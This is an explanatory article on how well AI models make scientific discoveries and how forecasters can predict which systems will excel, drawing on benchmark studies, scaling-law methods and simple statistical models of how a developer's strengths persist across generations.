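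How well a model answered questions about a subject didn't always predict how well it made discoveries in it either. No model predicted the properties of certain metal compounds well, yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million such compounds within 100 suggestions. The models answered questions about single chemical reactions well but struggled to plan whole syntheses, where the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.

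### Shared strengths and weaknesses in science

Before the projects, Song and colleagues gave ten models 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios. They then compared the scores in each scenario for the best model from each of four developers: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between every pair was above 0.8, so the models tended to do well and badly in the same scenarios. The four models also made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making porous materials called metal-organic frameworks.

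Some of this correlation arises because some scenarios are harder than others. GPT-5 scored 85% on working out how to make a molecule and 23% on identifying a molecule from its magnetic resonance spectrum, which may be harder for any language model. If scenario difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each model's own strengths and weaknesses add an independent standard deviation of 10, the correlation between two models is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8. The two models would still typically differ by more than 10 points in a given scenario.

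Song and colleagues suggest that the shared weaknesses come from similar pretraining data rather than architecture. They didn't test this, but it is plausible given what other studies have found about shared errors. They also built a set of 86 especially hard questions, choosing ones that the leading models had mostly got wrong. Every model scored below 12% on this set, but the way the questions were chosen makes the low scores less informative.

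No model was best at all eight projects, but by itself that is weak evidence that the models had different strengths. If four models were equally good and luck decided each project, one model would win all eight only about once in 16,000 tries. DeepSeek-R1's results are better evidence of a lasting strength, because it came first or second in nearly all the projects where reasoning helped.

The evaluation tested models from 2025 or earlier. Song and colleagues concluded that all of them were far from scientific superintelligence, but that is weak evidence about the models that proved theorems in 2026. Newer models may also share fewer weaknesses, or different ones.

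*SDABench*, from July 2026, is somewhat more recent. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, tested 15 models on six kinds of data analysis, using synthetic datasets in five sciences. Predictive questions ask for unknown or future values, and mechanistic questions ask what process produced the data. Each question had an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

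| Model | Overall, open-ended | Predictive, open-ended | Predictive, multiple-choice | Mechanistic, open-ended | Mechanistic, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 34.5 | 58.3 | 47.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 35.8 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.8 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 55.3 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 52.8 | 75.3 |

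The three best models are within three points of one another overall, but Gemini leads by far on predictive questions, and Kimi on open-ended mechanistic ones. With 400 test questions of each kind, chance could explain gaps of about seven points, or somewhat more because many questions share a dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain Kimi's 23-point lead over GPT-5.4.

But Kimi's lead disappears in the multiple-choice version, where GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 on predictive questions shrinks from 19 points to about five. So the apparent profile depends on the question format as well as the subject, and multiple-choice questions are unlike most real research.

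Fine-tuning the small Llama model on similar questions raised its overall score from 5.0% to 55.3%, close to the best models, without any change in architecture. The training and test questions came from the same collection of datasets and templates, so this doesn't show that the model is good at science in general. It does show that a model may score low on a scientific task only because nobody has trained it for that task.

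### What the announcements leave out

A list of discoveries doesn't show how many problems each system tried. A company that tries 1,000 open problems and solves 2% of them can announce 20 results, while one that tries 50 and solves 20% can announce only ten, despite its higher success rate. Companies rarely say which problems their models failed to solve. They also choose fields that suit their models or attract attention, so a system may have no discoveries in a field because the company wasn't interested in it.

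The systems also differ in how much computation they use. On the 86 hardest questions in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, GPT-5 Pro correctly answered nine that every other model missed, but it cost 12 times as much as GPT-5. With web access, Claude Opus 5.5 processed more than five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra on the physics problems and solved slightly fewer. Without knowing how much computation each discovery took, we can't tell whether a system is efficient or relied on a large search.

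Above all, researchers can't use this record to isolate the effect of architecture when the architectures are secret. A fairer test would give the same tools, the same budget and the same unsolved problems, chosen in advance, to open models with similar training but different architectures, such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid.

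## How can a forecaster predict which systems will be strong at discovery?

A forecaster should first predict each system's general capability, which existing methods predict fairly well, and then adjust for its particular strengths. The adjustment should usually be small, unless a strength has lasted through several generations or a rival's design has a limit that training can't remove. However, researchers have tested these methods on benchmark scores, and a high score doesn't mean a system will make discoveries.

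### How much of a speciality carries over

Suppose a system's expected score on a discovery task is

score = G + u

where G is the score of a typical system with the same general capability, and u is the residual, the extra amount that comes from the system's developer or design. For the developer's next system,

u_next = r·u + e

where r is the fraction of the old residual that carries over, and e is the effect of whatever the developer newly changes, which is zero on average.

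In a hypothetical example, a system scores 10 points more than expected from its general capability. After three generations, its developer's expected advantage is 10·r³ points, which is about 5 points if r is 0.8 and about 0.3 points if r is 0.3.

Systems continue to differ even when r is low, because each generation brings new changes. If e has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of the residuals settles at 5/√(1 − r²), which is 8.3 points when r is 0.8 and 5.2 when r is 0.3. But when r is 0.3, past strengths are little help in predicting which system will be ahead. If e follows a bell curve, the developer that started with a residual of 10 points has a 76% chance of still having a positive residual after three generations when r is 0.8, and a 52% chance when r is 0.3.

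General progress can also outweigh the advantage of specialising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A 5-point advantage from specialising would therefore equal about four months of general progress, and a rival system released six months later may well be ahead in the specialist's own field.

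Some architectural limits, however, persist across generations. A recurrent network's fixed-size memory restricts what it can copy, so r is close to 1 for that weakness until the developer changes the design.

### Estimating r

A forecaster could estimate r by calculating residuals for several generations of systems from many developers, then measuring how well each residual predicts the next. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering could supply the residuals for those two fields.

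Measurement noise makes this estimate too low. If the true residuals and the noise both have a standard deviation of 3 points, half of the measured variance is noise, and an r of 0.8 is estimated as 0.4. Comparing systems two generations apart as well corrects this. The covariance between residuals one generation apart is r·V, where V is the variance of the true residuals, and the covariance two generations apart is r²·V. Dividing the second by the first gives r. This works if the noise is independent from one generation to the next, which it won't be if a developer keeps training for the same tests.

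r probably varies by field, since in Epoch AI's data Claude's advantage in software engineering has persisted more than its weakness in mathematics. To estimate r for discovery, a forecaster would need to run the same research tasks on several generations of systems from each developer, using tasks hard enough that the newest systems could still score differently.

### When a better exponent matters

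A difference in scaling exponents grows with computation instead of fading, but it may take too long to matter. Take a new design whose loss falls with an exponent of 0.12 and an established one with an exponent of 0.10. At today's scale, the new design's loss is higher by a fraction h. The two designs draw level when computation has grown by a factor of

(1 + h)^(1/(0.12 − 0.10)) = (1 + h)^50

With a 10% handicap, that factor is about 117. With a 50% handicap, it is about 640 million. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the new design would catch up after about 3 years in the first case and 12.6 years in the second. The table shows how much the answer depends on the gap between the exponents:

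| Gap between exponents | Growth in computation to overcome a 10% handicap | Years at 5× a year | Growth in computation to overcome a 50% handicap | Years at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14,000 times | 5.9 | 4 × 10^17 times | 25 |
| 0.02 | 117 times | 3.0 | 640 million times | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 times | 1.2 | 3,300 times | 5.0 |
| 0.15 | 1.9 times | 0.4 | 15 times | 1.7 |

The last row is close to the measured gap in exponents between the two best designs for predicting the forces on atoms, so a forecaster should give weight to exponents in that field, although budgets for such models may not grow fivefold a year. For refinements to the transformer, the measured gap was only 0.004. With a gap that small, the design with the better exponent would need about 15 years of fivefold growth to overcome even a 10% handicap.

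Training computation may also grow more slowly in future. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs can keep growing fivefold a year only if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer. If training computation also grew 2.5-fold a year, the 3 years would become 5 and the 12.6 years would become 22.

Someone also has to fund the new design while it is behind. At today's scale, a design with a 50% handicap and an exponent of 0.12 needs about 29 times as much computation to match the established one. Few developers would accept that for a decade, so a design with the better exponent may never reach the crossing point.

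Even a correct forecast of loss may not show which system is more useful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) ranked a varied group of reasoning models by their loss and compared that ranking with their performance. The average rank correlation was 0.36, versus 0.81 for measures based on expert solutions to tasks.

### Predicting hard tasks from easier ones

Forecasters can avoid relying on loss by predicting performance on a hard task from scores on ordinary benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 open base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, usually with the same training recipe. For a model in family f,

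capability = θ_f·log C + ν_f

log-odds of success on a task = β·capability + α

Here C is training computation, and capability is a set of three numbers that the researchers calculated from ordinary benchmark scores with principal component analysis. The values of θ and ν differ between families because some families get more capability from the same computation. But β and α are the same for every family, so two models with equal capability should do equally well on the task, even if they come from different families. A forecaster can therefore predict a model's result from its ordinary benchmark scores, even when developers keep its architecture and training computation secret.

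In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted each task's equation to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. On several tasks that earlier researchers had thought unpredictable, such as unscrambling words, these predictions were much more accurate than ones based on training computation. They also predicted GPT-4's results as an agent from the results of much weaker models. The fitted equations they published in May 2024 gave accurate predictions for models released over the next four months, including one with 405 billion parameters.

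Kearns tested the approach on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, he calculated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the equation to the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 when he used only the number of parameters, and the error was smaller on every task. His own method, which allows for measurement error in the benchmarks, had an average squared error of 1.16, but the improvement over 1.47 was not statistically significant.

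A forecaster could apply this method to discovery by running existing models on a set of research tasks and fitting the same equation. A few models may be enough, since Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same predictions from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47. But the equation works only if research ability follows from what ordinary benchmarks measure. Song and colleagues found that models did consistently worse on the Scientific Discovery Evaluation than on general science benchmarks, and that larger models and more reasoning brought diminishing returns. A forecaster should therefore fit the equation to research results rather than assume that a gain on science questions will carry over in full.

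### Giving each family its own efficiency

Ruan and colleagues' equation for tasks requires benchmark scores, so it can't predict a model that doesn't exist yet. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict larger members of a family from smaller ones. They assume that a few underlying skills explain benchmark scores, and that each skill depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

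skill = α + β₁·log N + β₂·log D + β₃·log N·log D

Each family has its own α for each skill, which represents how efficiently it turns resources into that skill. All families share the β's.

The researchers tested this on 12 benchmarks by hiding every model in a family except the smallest and predicting how the others would perform. On average, the errors were similar to or smaller than those of competing formulas. The method also predicted how much the largest models in three families would gain from repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Such predictions are useful for discovery because one success in many attempts can be enough.

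The fitted skills suggest that different abilities need different forecasts. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both model size and the amount of training text. Instruction-following varied much more with the model family and its later training.

Because the β's are shared, *Sloth* always predicts that an efficient family will stay ahead of a less efficient one of the same size and training, so it can't predict that one architecture will overtake another. Sharing the β's is reasonable for closely related transformers, which improve at about the same rate, but not for designs with different exponents. The method also usually needs results from at least one model in the family, so a forecaster may have to wait for a developer to release a small model of the new generation before predicting the large one.

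### How accurate are forecasts over time?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict the best models' scores on six benchmarks. They fitted each method to the older of 38 models and tested it on the newer ones. The best method predicted the general capability factor from the release date, then the benchmark score from that factor. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date and 11.9 for predicting it directly from training computation.

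An 8-point error is larger than the 5-point speciality left after three generations in the example above. So even when r is high, uncertainty about general capability can matter more to the forecast than a developer's past strengths.

These methods assume that past trends continue. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in general capability as it stood in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, and found that the forecast would have been slightly too low for the following year. The earlier benchmark data could not have shown that a new training method was about to speed up progress.

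### Which limits stayed put

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how good a model can get with a given amount of pretraining computation. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of post-trained models fall below. They then checked whether about 98% of the models from the next few months also fell below it.

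| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 operations | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Moved up somewhat |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | Kept moving up |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. When the researchers tested another 2,400 open models, some from as late as March 2026, the old curves still held in most cases, and hard mathematics was again the main exception. By the end of the period, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters had risen from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of each rise may come from training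 on more text, because this comparison fixed the number of parameters but not the computation.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a likely reason that performance in mathematics improved, though Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. If it is the reason, forecasts based on computation alone will be too low when developers start using such training in a new field.

The method could also help detect a better architecture. If 10% of new models scored above a curve that only 2% should exceed, something would have changed, and a forecaster would have to find out whether the cause was the architecture or the training recipe. But the main tests compared old and new models only at similar amounts of computation, so they don't show how well the curves predict models larger than any built before.

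Zhang and colleagues also broke the scores down into components. The first three accounted for about 95% of the variance, but only the first, the general factor, clearly rose with computation. Knowing how much computation a system was trained with therefore helps to predict its overall level but is little help in predicting its profile of strengths and weaknesses.

### What to look up for each system

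For the profile, a forecaster needs facts about the system and the field:

- **Training data.** A low score may only mean that nobody has trained the system for the task, as with the small Llama model before its fine-tuning on data analysis. It therefore matters whether the developer is collecting data in the field.
- **Checkable feedback.** A proof checker or a reliable simulation makes both reinforcement learning and large searches practical in a field.
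- **Tools.** Pimpale and colleagues' simple software let Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. The best public software for the same model solved 62%. A gap of that size can easily outweigh the difference between two rival models.
- **Computation.** Training computation helps to predict general capability, and the budget for running the system determines how many attempts it gets.
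- **Architectural limits.** These matter only when the task depends on them. A fixed-size memory is a handicap in searching a long laboratory record for one measurement, but not in a short calculation.

Architectural limits are worth checking separately because ordinary benchmarks may not reveal them. A test on documents as long as those the system will actually handle would be better evidence than its average score.

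### How "deep" and "contingent" worlds change the forecast

The forecast also depends on whether general capability is a single ability that helps everywhere, which Epoch AI calls "deep", or the result of separate work on each field, which it calls "contingent".

Let w be the fraction of a general improvement that carries over to a field nobody has trained for, so w is 1 in a fully deep world and 0 in a fully contingent one. Take two invented systems that both score 30 at designing crystals. In the next generation, system A gains 20 points of general capability with no training on crystals. System B gains only 5, but its developer adds training that is worth another 10 points on crystals. Their expected scores are

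A = 30 + 20w

B = 30 + 5w + 10

A leads B by 48 to 44.5 if w is 0.9, but B leads by 41 to 34 if w is 0.2. They tie when w is two-thirds. A forecaster who thinks the world is mostly deep should therefore follow general capability, while one who thinks it is mostly contingent should look at which fields each developer is paying to improve.

A speciality also lasts for different reasons under the two views. In a contingent world, r stays high while a developer keeps investing in the same field, and it can fall suddenly when the developer changes its priorities. In that case, a forecaster should pay more attention to announced plans and purchases of training data than to the past average of r.

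Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the choice between these explanations as open, but reports some evidence that w is well above zero for tasks close to what models have trained on. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on. They also rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is less clear how far this extends to tasks whose results are hard to check. A forecaster may therefore be safer predicting that a system will prove a theorem in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics than that it will choose a good experiment in an unfamiliar branch of biology.

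In a contingent world, developers with less money may concentrate on a few central fields such as coding. Their systems could then be close behind the leaders on well-known tests but much further behind in chemistry or materials science, so a forecaster who knew only their general scores would overrate them.
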